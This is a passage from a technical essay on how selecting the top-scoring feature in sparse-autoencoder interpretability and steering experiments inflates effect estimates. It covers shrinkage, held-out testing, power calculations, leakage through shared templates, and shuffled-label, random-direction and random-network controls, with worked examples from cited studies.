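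In the running example, the top feature's measured effect exceeds its own expected true effect by 0.29 and that of the truly best feature by about 0.20. The regret is about 0.09. The 0.29 is the relevant figure for a paper that reports what its named feature does, and the 0.20 is relevant to a paper about how far any single feature can move the behaviour.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants, running each setting 20,000 times. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly equal treatments, and it shrank as the sample or the difference between treatments grew. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, they recommended the uncorrected measurement, which they call the plug-in estimate, because a correction at that point mostly adds noise.

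In closer contests, the choice of method depends on the purpose:

- Split-sample estimation chooses the winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other. It nearly eliminates the bias in the winner's own effect, but the estimate is noisier and the worse treatment wins more often.
- Cross-fitting does this twice, with the halves swapped, and averages the two results. Berman and colleagues recommend it for reducing bias when treatments are tied or nearly tied. If the halves choose different winners, though, the average doesn't describe either one.
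- The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing data, repeats the selection in each, and subtracts the average overstatement it finds. It did well for some small and moderate differences, but some versions overcorrected near ties.
- The plug-in rule of choosing the highest measurement had the lowest regret, because it uses all the data to choose.

Most of these simulations had two treatments, and none had more than ten. The largest were based on data from a commercial testing platform, and in those, the bias grew with the number of treatments. A search through 1,000 features has many more near-ties. The two largest true effects in the running example differ by about 0.03 standard deviations of an individual answer, far below the 0.8 at which the plug-in estimate becomes safe to use.

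The bootstrap would also correct too little in the running example. It treats the measured effects as the true ones, but the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.112, while the true effects have one of 0.05. This makes the features look further apart than they are, and selection look more reliable than it is. The bootstrap would subtract about 0.22 from the top measurement, leaving roughly 0.15, twice the expected true effect.

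### The same formula in self-improving language models

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied the shrinkage formula to systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the system scores them on a small set of tasks. It keeps the best one if it beats the current version. For the best-scoring version in a round, the expected overstatement is

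(1 − real share) × standard deviation of measured gains × expected maximum

The expected maximum is 1.03 with four candidates and 1.77 with 16. With the 1,000 candidates in the running example it is 3.24, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.112 × 3.24 = 0.29, the same as before.

To test the formula, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate in some runs on 600 separate questions not used in the selection. They compared the winner's lead over the average candidate on the selection tasks with its lead on these questions. With 16 selection tasks, the lead on the separate questions was only 1% to 51% of the lead on the selection tasks, depending on the model and task. The bell-curve formula predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, and using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error to 0.034. The bell-curve formula overestimated the scores' reliability when a few very bad rewrites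 widened the distribution.

They then looked at rewrites that systems had accepted in the first round, again with 16 tasks. The average overstatement was 9.1 percentage points, and the model predicted 9.0 after adjusting for the system keeping only apparent improvements. The averages agree closely, but the model made large errors in both directions on individual tasks. It predicted 7.0 points for a task that involved sorting banking questions, where the actual overstatement was 12.9. For another task, it predicted 5.9 points when the overstatement was 1.9. These figures are each based on only four to six rewrites, so they may be noisy.

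The systems reused the same tasks in later rounds, and the formula does not cover this reuse. At the end, systems with 16 selection tasks scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on separate questions. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, a newer model started from instructions that already worked well. On the two tasks tested, the reported gains with 16 selection tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

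### What shrinkage needs to know

Shrinkage needs the spread of the true effects, which researchers can't observe directly. If they assume the wrong spread, they get the wrong answer from the same measurement of +0.36:

| Assumed standard deviation of true effects | Real share | Expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.29 |

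A researcher who expects large effects will hardly correct the top measurement at all, while one who expects tiny effects will dismiss it.

The empirical Bayes approach estimates the spread of the true effects from the whole list. The measured effects have a variance of about 0.0125, and subtracting the known noise variance of 0.01 leaves 0.0025. With 1,000 independent features, chance error in this estimate could put the top feature's expected effect anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.10. With only ten features, the estimate would have nearly a 40% chance of being zero or less, which would shrink every effect to the average. A team using this method therefore has to keep the measurements of all the features it tested, including those it doesn't want to write about.

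The estimate also depends on an accurate standard error. If the researchers believed the standard error was 0.10 but it was actually 0.112, they would find the same 0.0025 even if no feature had any effect. They could easily make this mistake, for example by treating 50 answers as independent when many of the prompts are slight variations on one another.

The bell-curve formula can give the wrong estimate, even with the correct standard deviation, if the true effects don't follow a bell curve. Suppose that 15 features in 16 have no effect and the rest have effects with a standard deviation of 0.20. The overall variance is again 0.0025, but a measurement of +0.36 now has an expected true effect of about 0.24, because it probably comes from one of the few features that have an effect. The formula would still give 0.07. Researchers can check the full list for signs of this, since the top measurement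 in such a study would usually be around 0.5.

Andrews and colleagues found this kind of error in estimates of how neighbourhoods affect children's later income, which a bell curve fitted imperfectly. In simulations based on 50 US urban areas, the share of empirical Bayes intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% to over 80%, depending on the area. The share tended to be lower where the bell curve fitted worse.

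Shrinkage also can't remove an error that stays the same when the measurement is repeated. Suppose the grader mistakes rambling answers for uncertain ones. A feature that makes the model ramble will then score high on any set of prompts, and its effect will look like part of the real spread. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a similar problem with models that predict how well refugees will do in different cities. In one simulation, no way of assigning refugees could beat random assignment, but evaluating the chosen assignments with predictive models showed employment gains of around 60%.

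## Testing the chosen feature on data that did not choose it

The shrinkage formula estimates how much of the top feature's +0.36 is luck, but it relies on an assumed spread of true effects. Measuring the feature again doesn't require that assumption. If the researchers steer with the feature on prompts that weren't used in the ranking, the noise in the new measurement is independent of the noise in the ranking. The new estimate is then right on average, whatever the true effect is.

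### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call skipping this step circular analysis or, often, double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review papers, defines it as selecting part of the data after the fact, by a criterion that bears on the outcome, and then testing the outcome on the same data. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, credits the warning against it to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who described the problem in 2009. In brain imaging, circular analysis typically means finding the regions that respond most strongly and then testing them on the same scans.

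In the guide's own example, researchers compare groups of neurons rather than search for a winner. They record neurons before and after some manipulation and find no overall change. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. Noise alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the manipulation does nothing, the rates follow a bell curve, and half of the variance in the first recording is noise. The quieter half of the neurons will average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean in the first recording and 0.4 below it in the second, so they appear to speed up. The busier half appear to slow down by the same amount.

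*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early paper that stated openly, "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". Researchers often alternate between plotting and testing for months, until they can't remember which came first. A team that tries steering with a few features while it is still deciding how to rank them can easily end up in the same position.

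If none of the 1,000 features in the running example had any effect, the top one would still test as significant almost every time on the answers used to choose it. On new prompts, it would test as significant 5% of the time, which is the false positive rate set by the threshold.

### Which selections bias a test

A feature can be validly tested on the same data used to choose it if, under the null hypothesis, the test result is independent of the scores used to rank the features. If the two are dependent, a feature that ranks first by chance will also tend to do well in the test by chance.

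Suppose no feature has an effect, and the ranking score and the test statistic, both measured in standard errors, follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The test statistic is then ρ times the score plus an independent remainder. The highest-scoring of 1,000 features has an average score of 3.24, so its test statistic averages 3.24ρ instead of zero.

| Correlation (ρ) | Winner's average test statistic | Chance of p < 0.05 with no effect |
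|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 1 | 3.2 | over 99.99% |

A correlation of 0.5 arises, for example, if the selection and test sets are the same size and share half their answers. A correlation of 0.1 does little harm.

The test of a chosen feature is biased if the score used to rank the features predicts the chance error in that test. Researchers want the score to predict a feature's true effect, and this does not bias the test.

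Researchers sometimes justify selecting and testing on the same data by arguing that the two measures are unrelated. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information* chose brain regions by how much their blood-oxygen signal revealed about what a person was perceiving, then tested whether this information rose and fell with the power of certain brain waves. It defended the choice with moderate evidence that the brain waves themselves carried no such information. This is the right kind of argument, but moderate evidence of independence is a weaker safeguard than new recordings.

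### A mild case with aircraft images

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for recognisable features in a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft. The network divides each image into a grid of 49 patches, and the SAE has 8,192 features. Sharma ranked the features by their average activation on the 50 test-set patches that activated each one most. From the top 100, Sharma picked eight that seemed to correspond to parts of an aircraft, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma then ablated each feature on the same 50 patches used to rank it.

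Ranking and ablation use the same data, but the circularity is mild. The network gives the same activation every time it sees an image, so no random measurement error carries over from one step to the other. Sharma also chose the eight features for their variety and appearance, not for their ablation results.

The overlap limits what the ablations can measure. The test set has about 1,000 images, or 49,000 patches, so Sharma ablated each feature on the 0.1% of patches where it was most active. Ablation removes more where a feature is more active, so these patches changed the most. The results can show whether a feature matters where it is strongest, but they would overstate its effect on a typical image. This is a minor problem for Sharma's aim of finding out whether the features look interpretable and have some bearing on the classification. For a numerical claim about one feature, Sharma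 could have ranked the features on the validation images, a separate set of the same size.

### Ways to separate selection from testing

The usual solution is to divide the data into a selection set and a test set. Researchers use the selection set to rank features, read examples, adjust settings and choose a candidate. They then test that candidate once on the test set.

Dividing existing data weakens both the choice of feature and the test. If the researchers in the running example used 25 of the 50 prompts in each arm to choose a feature, the standard error in the ranking would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. The expected true effect of their top feature would fall from 0.072 to 0.054, because a noisier ranking is more likely to put a weaker feature first. A test on the other 25 prompts in each arm would be valid, but it would have only about a 7% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

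It is usually better to keep all the existing data for selection and collect new data for the test. The search used 100,000 answers, 100 for each of 1,000 features. The test involves a single feature, so even 1,500 new answers would add only 1.5% to the total.

Cross-fitting, which swaps the halves and averages the results, would provide little evidence about any particular feature here, because selecting on each half would give the same feature less than 1% of the time. It can still measure how well a ranking method works, and Guo and colleagues used the idea for that purpose. They chose sets of up to ten features on four fifths of the prompts and ablated them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. Ablating sets chosen by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation, had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation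 in all 28 combinations of model and task.

Another option is to use the same data for both purposes and correct the test for the selection. Inference conditional on selection asks how unusual the result is among studies in which this feature would have come first. The second feature measured +0.33, so the top one could only have won with a measurement above that. If it has no effect, the probability of reaching 3.6 standard errors, given that it exceeds 3.3, is

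P(Z > 3.6) / P(Z > 3.3) = 0.00016 / 0.00048 = 0.33

where Z is a draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.33 is no evidence of an effect. Had the top feature measured +0.45 with the same runner-up, the result would have been 0.007, so the method does reward a clear lead.

The conditional method gives very little information when the top candidates have similar scores. The conditional 95% confidence interval for the top feature runs from about −0.88 to 0.52, and the lower end is impossible because steering can't reduce a rate of one half by 88 percentage points. The method also needs a selection rule that a statistician can write down. "We read the examples and picked the clearest" is hard to condition on, whereas a test on new data is valid however the researchers chose the feature.

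### How many prompts the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, comparing two rates near one half requires

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 3.92 / δ²

prompts in each arm, where δ is the true effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer. The test calls a result significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true effect has to lie another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of results to pass.

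Detecting the expected true effect after shrinkage, 0.072, requires about 750 prompts per arm. Researchers who believe the measured +0.36 will conclude they need about 30.

| Effect the test is designed for | Prompts per arm | Power if the true effect is 0.072 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 30 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 98 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 392 | 52% |
| 0.072 | 756 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 98% |

The small test will probably fail, and the researchers may then abandon a feature that works. If it succeeds, it will overstate the effect because of the same winner's curse that the test was meant to remove. With 30 prompts per arm, a measured effect must be at least 0.25 to be significant, so any significant positive result will be at least three and a half times too large.

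With 750 prompts per arm, the chance of a significant positive result is about 66%, not 80%, because 0.072 is only the average of what the true effect might be. The effect could be 0.03, or slightly negative, and the 66% averages over these possibilities. Raising it to 80% would take about 1,900 prompts per arm. A team that can't estimate the spread of true effects can instead design the test to detect the smallest effect that would matter to it.

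Some design choices reduce the number of prompts needed. The ranking already predicts the direction of the effect, so the researchers can commit to a one-sided test, which needs about 600 prompts per arm instead of 750. They can also run the model with and without steering on the same prompts, so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out. If the two answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, about 375 prompts are enough, each answered twice.

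The final estimate should come from the test data alone. Pooling the original 50 prompts per arm with 750 new ones would raise the expected estimate from 0.072 to 0.09, because it would bring back some of the selection bias from the original prompts.

### Leaks between the two parts

A split can fail without anybody noticing. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* repeats an earlier warning about circular analysis, that "when it's hard to see how, it can still be happening". When a split fails in a feature search, the cause is often something the selection and test prompts share.

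Researchers often write a few dozen templates and fill in different names or dates. If they divide the prompts at random, both parts contain the same templates. Suppose that a quarter (0.0025) of the noise variance in the running example came from features happening to suit particular templates. The top feature's luck with those templates would carry over to the test, which would show an effect of 0.36 × 0.005 / 0.0125 = 0.14 on average, twice the expected true effect. Adding more prompts from the same templates would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Researchers can prevent it by keeping all prompts from a template in the same part.

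Guo and colleagues split their prompts at random into a selection set and a test set. They removed ten test prompts that also appeared in the selection set, but the two sets still share templates, and the subtraction task has only one template. As a possible extension, they mention methods that treat each template as a unit.

Shared templates within the test data can also make a result look more certain than it is. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of treating related observations as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, he found it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%. Suppose the 750 prompts in each arm came from 25 templates, different ones in each arm, and answers from the same template had a correlation of 0.1. The variance of each rate would be 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what the usual formula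 gives. The 750 prompts would provide as much information as about 190 independent prompts, and a test that ignored this would produce a false positive 32% of the time.

Using the same automated grader for selection and testing also links the two sets of data, since a grader that scores rambling as uncertainty will do so on new prompts too. The researchers can check a sample of the test answers by hand or use a second grader from a different model family.

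Researchers also introduce selection bias if they try six steering strengths on the test prompts and report the best result. If all six strengths had the same true effect and each were tested on 750 new prompts per arm, the highest estimate would be too high by 0.033 on average, nearly half of the expected effect. Researchers should choose the strength on the selection data instead. Guo and colleagues set the size of their steering steps from the spread of each feature's values in the test data. This is much less serious because the spread does not depend on how the model responded to steering, but they still label those comparisons descriptive.

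### A three-way split in practice

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes an experiment on whether features do what their top examples suggest. The team trained four SAEs, one for each of two layers in two small Pythia language models. They used 60% of 1,200 text sequences to train the SAEs, 20% to choose and name features, and 20% to test them. Each part was a continuous block of Wikipedia text, so the parts contained different articles.

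On the second part, the team identified the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when each feature was active. It called this factor enrichment and treated the token as the feature's concept. It took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, 600 in all. On the third part, it ablated each of these features and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. It counted a feature as supported if ablating it hurt predictions of its own concept significantly more than other predictions.

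Of the features that the team could test, 45% passed the ablation test. The team ablated matched controls in the same way, using features from the same layer that were about as active but had different concepts, and only 0.5% passed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points, so enrichment is clearly informative about a feature's effect. But it is an unreliable guide to any single feature, since only 55% passed even among the ten most enriched features from each SAE.

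The split also revealed a problem that the team would have missed by reusing data. They could not test 191 of the 600 features because their concepts were too rare in the third part, and another four had no suitable control. Of the 191, 118 had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend". That token appeared 140 times in the second part, all in one article, and never in the third. Without a split, the team would have tested these 118 features on the same article that had led to their selection. Counting all the untestable features as failures lowers the success rate from 45% to 31%.

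Enrichment was not the team's first attempt at a ranking. Ranking by how often features were active favoured those that were nearly always on, and every one of the top features had "the" as its concept. The team then tried ranking by enrichment without a minimum count for the concept. Suppose a token occurs c times in N positions, and a feature is active f times, including all c of them. The enrichment is

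(c / f) / (c / N) = N / f

and c cancels out. A feature that is active 30 times in 30,000 positions scores 1,000 whether its token occurs 30 times or only three. The twelve highest-ranked features had concepts that occurred between 3 and 29 times, too few for an ablation test. The team therefore required at least 60 occurrences.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports that the team also changed the test after seeing a result, and it lists the changes. The team had written down its main comparison and decision rules on 1 September 2026, before its first run with matched controls. In that run, 46% of the selected features and 7% of the controls passed. The team then introduced the three-way split, redefined a feature's concept, changed the ablation and the standard error, and gave each feature three controls instead of one. These changes did not create the difference between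 selected features and controls, which was already 39 points in the first run. The fall in the control rate is less informative, because part of it comes from requiring a majority of three controls to pass. With one control per feature, the new rate would have been 2%.

The features that failed may still have an effect. To check the test's sensitivity, the team ablated directions it had computed from gradients to influence each concept. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller model but only 7% in one layer of the larger model, because ablating them there usually hurt other predictions more. Failing the test in that layer is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

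### When the ranking measures something else

Testing a chosen feature on new data corrects for the luck that helped it rank highly, but not for a mismatch between the quantity researchers ranked and the effect they claim. If a team ranks features by correlation with a behaviour and finds the same correlation on new prompts, it has confirmed the correlation but may still be wrong about what steering the feature will do.

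Guo and colleagues prove that observational scores do not generally determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and researchers observe two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The output could be x₁ or x₁ + 5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. Both formulas fit the observations perfectly, so every correlation, difference in means or probe weight is the same for both. But if the researchers steer by one unit along the second coordinate, the output does not change under the first formula and rises by 5 under the second. The 5 could be any other number, positive or negative, so the observations do not determine even the sign of the effect.

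Real activations have far more dimensions than this, and they vary across prompts in only some of them. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven points can vary in at most ten dimensions, while the smallest model has 768 per token. Typically, over 99.9% of a steering step's length lay outside the dimensions in which the prompts varied.

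A larger and more varied set of prompts might explore those dimensions, but a score that considers one feature at a time would still have trouble distinguishing features that nearly always occur together. If the output depends entirely on the second of two such features, the first will correlate with the output almost as strongly, but steering with it will do nothing. Researchers with access to the model's weights can avoid both problems by computing the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small step in any direction.

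Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate them, across four language models and eleven tasks. They zero-ablated one feature at a time and compared the change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a linear probe. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

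The probe reads only the final token, where many features are inactive, so it often predicts no change. Guo and colleagues count that as an error, so these numbers don't show that the probe is worse than a coin toss. They also tried probes that averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. These mostly solved the problem but still disagreed with the gradient about the direction in 16% to 54% of cases. The gradient also has an advantage, because it comes from the same prompt that is then ablated.

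The mismatch affects which feature ranks first. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues took the features that had passed their observational selection and found the one with the largest response to steering. With a small steering step, the observational ranking put that feature first in 4 of the 28 cases, compared with about 3 expected from picking at random. Ranking by gradient put it first in all 28. Because a gradient describes small steps, the gradient's count fell to 16 when the step was as large as the feature's highest activation, and to 5 at five times that size. They call this comparison descriptive because the gradients and the steering results come from the same prompts.

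A top-ranked feature can have little effect on the output if the output is almost insensitive to that feature's direction. On the prompt about the language spoken in Turkey, ablating the first-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but affected the output less. The 23rd feature also had the larger effect on two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, though the changes were only 0.014 and 0.007.

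Guo and colleagues call the example post hoc. Their selection rule required features chosen by gradient to have a larger effect than those chosen by the observational score, and one case qualified. The 28 comparisons are better evidence of how often the mismatch matters.

In the running example, the ranking matches the claim as long as the researchers claim only that steering with the feature makes the model express more uncertainty. If they also claim that the model relies on this feature when it hedges, they need an ablation test on new prompts where the feature is active. The two kinds of test often give different results. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation failed to support 222 of the 405 features tested, but adding the feature where it was normally inactive supported 100 of those 222.

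## Controls that go through the same selection

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its answers, so researchers often compare a feature's steering effect with that of a random direction of the same length. This comparison favors the feature if they picked it as the best of 1,000 but used the first random direction they drew. If steering with the feature raises the rate of expressed uncertainty by 36 percentage points and steering with the random direction raises it by two, some of that gap may come from the selection.

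### Why one random direction is an unfair control

Suppose that neither the 1,000 features nor the random direction has any effect. All 1,001 measurements are then draws from the same noise distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the random direction will beat the top feature in only one study in 1,001. The top feature will average +0.32 and the random direction zero, and a significance test on the difference will come out positive about two thirds of the time instead of 5%.

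Comparing the best feature with the average of 100 random directions is even less fair than comparing it with a single one. Averaging removes the noise from the control, but the feature keeps the noise that helped it get selected, so the test will come out positive almost every time, even if the feature is useless. Comparing the best feature with the best random direction is fairer, but only if there are as many random directions as features. The best of 1,000 useless features beats the best of 100 useless directions 91% of the time.

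Measuring the feature and the random direction again on new prompts removes the luck that came from selecting the feature. One random direction then controls fairly for noise, but still not for the search, because random directions can have real effects too. If their true effects had the same standard deviation as the features' effects, 0.05, the winner of a search over 1,000 random directions would also have an expected true effect of 0.07, and it would replicate just as well on new prompts. To claim that the SAE found something a random search would have missed, researchers need to search 1,000 random directions in the same way and test both winners on new prompts.

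### Repeating the search on shuffled data

The statisticians Westfall and Young developed a general method for comparing a winner with other winners. In the running example it would go as follows:

1. For each feature, mix the 50 answers with steering and the 50 without, and deal them at random into two new groups of 50.
2. Subtract one group's rate from the other's for every feature, rank all 1,000 results, and keep only the largest.
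3. Repeat this many times, to see how large the winner tends to be when steering does nothing.
4. Count the shuffles whose winner is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The extra 1 counts the real, unshuffled result, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. The p-value can therefore never be zero, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*.

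Shuffling takes almost no extra compute because it reuses the 100,000 answers the researchers already have. A control that uses random directions would need 100,000 new answers for each repetition, so 20 repetitions, about the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would need two million.

If the features are independent, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one false positive can replace the shuffling. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) shows that this works because the largest measurement exceeds a threshold whenever any measurement does. With 1,000 features and a standard error of 0.10, the largest measurement exceeds +0.39 in 5% of repetitions and +0.36 in about 15%, so the top feature's +0.36 is unremarkable. The earlier figure of 27% was higher because it also counted effects of −0.36 or below. The one-sided figure of about 15% is appropriate if the researchers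 decided beforehand to look only for features that increase uncertainty.

Nearly all the features in the example have some effect, but the winner would exceed +0.39 in only about 23% of such studies. The result also depends on which control the researchers use. If they used random directions with the same spread of true effects as the features, the best of 1,000 would exceed +0.36 in 47% of repetitions.

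### Overlapping features

Shuffling also accounts for correlated features. Suppose researchers rank features by how strongly they correlate with hedging on one shared set of prompts. They then shuffle the labels that mark which prompts led to hedging and leave the activations unchanged. Two features that respond to the same text will get nearly the same score in every shuffle, as they did in the real ranking. Together they raise the top score little more than one of them would alone, and the researchers don't have to estimate how much the features overlap.

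In the earlier case of 100 groups of ten near-duplicates, the top score in each shuffle would in effect be the best of 100 rather than 1,000. The threshold would fall from 3.88 standard errors to about 3.28, and the p-value for a score of 3.6 would fall from 0.15 to about 0.016.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, the threshold found by shuffling becomes practically as lenient as any that would still limit the family-wise error rate. Researchers could calculate the most lenient threshold directly only if they knew the correlations and which features have no effect. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many small independent groups and that few tests have real effects. SAE features may not meet either condition. The method can still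 control false positives then, but a less strict threshold might exist.

A small p-value from the shuffles shows that something on the list is related to the behaviour. To conclude that the named feature is related to it, researchers also need subset pivotality, the condition that the scores of unrelated features are distributed the same way whether or not other features are related to the behaviour. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this holds when each feature's test uses only the labels and that feature's own values, as a correlation does. It may not hold for coefficients from a regression on all the features together, because each coefficient depends on the other features.

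### What to repeat and how to shuffle

The repetition has to include every choice that helped produce the winning result. If the researchers searched three layers and six steering strengths, they should search all 18 combinations in each shuffle and keep the best result. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* applies a version of the method to such choices, taking the smallest p-value instead of the largest effect. The method suits these choices well because different analyses of the same data usually give similar results, and adding a near-duplicate analysis makes the correction only slightly stricter.

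Researchers can't rerun a step in which they read examples and pick the feature that makes most sense, but they don't need to if they picked the feature from the ranked list. The chosen feature scores no higher than the top one, so the threshold for the top feature is still valid, though stricter than necessary.

The scores also need a common scale. Of the two features compared at the start, the first has a difference in mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the second has a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With 50 prompts of each kind, the differences are 2.5 and 4.2 standard errors from zero. Suppose that half the features on the list have a standard deviation of 4 and half have 0.6. If the researchers rank by the raw difference, the largest value in nearly every shuffle will come from the noisier half. That sets the threshold at about 3.0, far too high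 for the second feature to reach. If they divide each difference by its standard error, the threshold is 3.9 for every feature, and the second feature passes. *gammaMAXT*, a paper on a faster version of the method for genetics, describes the same imbalance.

Shuffling also assumes exchangeability, meaning that rearranging the data would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true. Winkler and colleagues give the example of comparing men and women on a measurement that also changes with age. In a feature search, the prompts that lead to hedging may be longer than the others. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with uncertainty, so a feature that only tracks length could beat every shuffled winner. The researchers can avoid this by shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length. If all prompts from a template have the same label, they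 should shuffle whole templates, because shuffling individual prompts would make the shuffled winners too weak.

### Choosing a control

Shuffling is one of several controls, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether a search of this size would find an equally strong winner if no feature were related to the behaviour |
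| Random directions | Whether any change of this size to the activations would do as much |
| Features with matching activity | Whether the effect depends on what the feature responds to, or only on how active it is |
| Randomised weights | Whether the result depends on anything the model learned in training |

The enrichment experiment described earlier used controls matched for activity. The researchers in the running example need shuffled labels to rule out luck, and random directions to rule out an effect that any similar disturbance of the model would produce.

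A random direction is harder to match to a feature than it seems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few tokens have extremely large activations. Because of these tokens, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2. Replacing each activation's position along this direction with the average raised GPT-2's loss on ordinary text from 3.93 to 4.73. Doing the same to the second principal component, which accounts for far less variance, raised the loss by 0.29, while doing so to a random direction raised it by only 0.01. Almost any direction along which activations vary a lot would beat a random one in an ablation test, because ablating it changes the activations more. In steering, researchers can at least add vectors of the same length for the feature and the random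 direction.

How researchers draw the random directions can also reverse the result. Delisle and Tan tried to predict a token's position in the text from its activation along a single direction. In GPT-2, the first principal component explained 17% of the variance in position (on a log scale). The 95th percentile among 32 random directions was 21%, so the component looked ordinary. Among random directions perpendicular to the component, the 95th percentile was 8%, so the component looked informative. Both results are correct, and they differ because nearly all the variance in activations lies along the component, so the activation along most random directions largely reflects the component itself.

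### Random features from the same list

Features drawn at random from the SAE make a useful control for the ranking itself. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they ablated each one. They took the top 100 and a random 100 from one SAE in each of eight models. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from example texts. Another then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on other texts. The team ran this with Qwen describing and Mistral predicting, then with the roles swapped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores for five of the models were:

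| Model | Top 100, Qwen describes | Random 100, Qwen describes | Top 100, Mistral describes | Random 100, Mistral describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.734 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.586 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.783 |

In GPT-2, when Qwen wrote the descriptions, those of the features ranked most important were no better than guessing, while those of random features worked fairly well. Without the 100 random features, a reader might have blamed the SAE or the describing model instead of the ranking. In Llama, the top-ranked features scored 0.835 and random features 0.819, so without the control a reader might have credited the ranking for the score. The GPT-2 gap shrinks from 0.28 to 0.05 when the judges swap roles, so its size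 depends heavily on the judges.

This comparison is fair even though nobody selected the random features, because Delisle and Tan ranked the features on one set of articles, tested the descriptions on another, and compared the averages of whole groups. Comparing the best of the top 100 with the average random feature would have reintroduced selection bias.

Delisle and Tan trace the poor scores to the first principal component. An SAE can rebuild this component from many combinations of features whose other parts cancel out. Ablating one of these features disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature ranks near the top. The SAE's random starting point determines which combination it learns. In five of the ten models they examined for this, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with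 19 to 27 of 50 random features. When they trained SAEs on activations without the component, the top 100 features in GPT-2 scored 0.727 with Qwen writing the descriptions, close to the 0.757 for random features.

They also put random features through a second round of selection. From the top 50 features, they chose up to five that could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when they copied the features' values from a sentence with a different subject. When they excluded features near the first principal component from the ranking, this worked on 32% of test sentences in Pythia-1.4B and 9% in GPT-2. The same procedure never worked with sets of random features in any of the five models, so being able to pick the best five can't explain the 32%. Without that exclusion, the top 50 also scored zero in four of the five models.

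### Randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, extends the repeated search to untrained networks. Luck can explain the correlations it found in an untrained BERT, but other results are harder to deal with because luck does not explain them. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe's accuracy would hold up on new reviews, but it shows nothing about what the network learned.

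The paper's proposed test runs the complete method on many copies of the network with random weights, records how well the resulting explanation fits each copy, and compares the real network's result with these. The p-value is calculated in the same way as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles. If the method includes a search for the best feature, that search has to be repeated on every random network. For SAE features, this would normally mean training a new SAE on each one.

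Appendix A applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks in each of three experiments:

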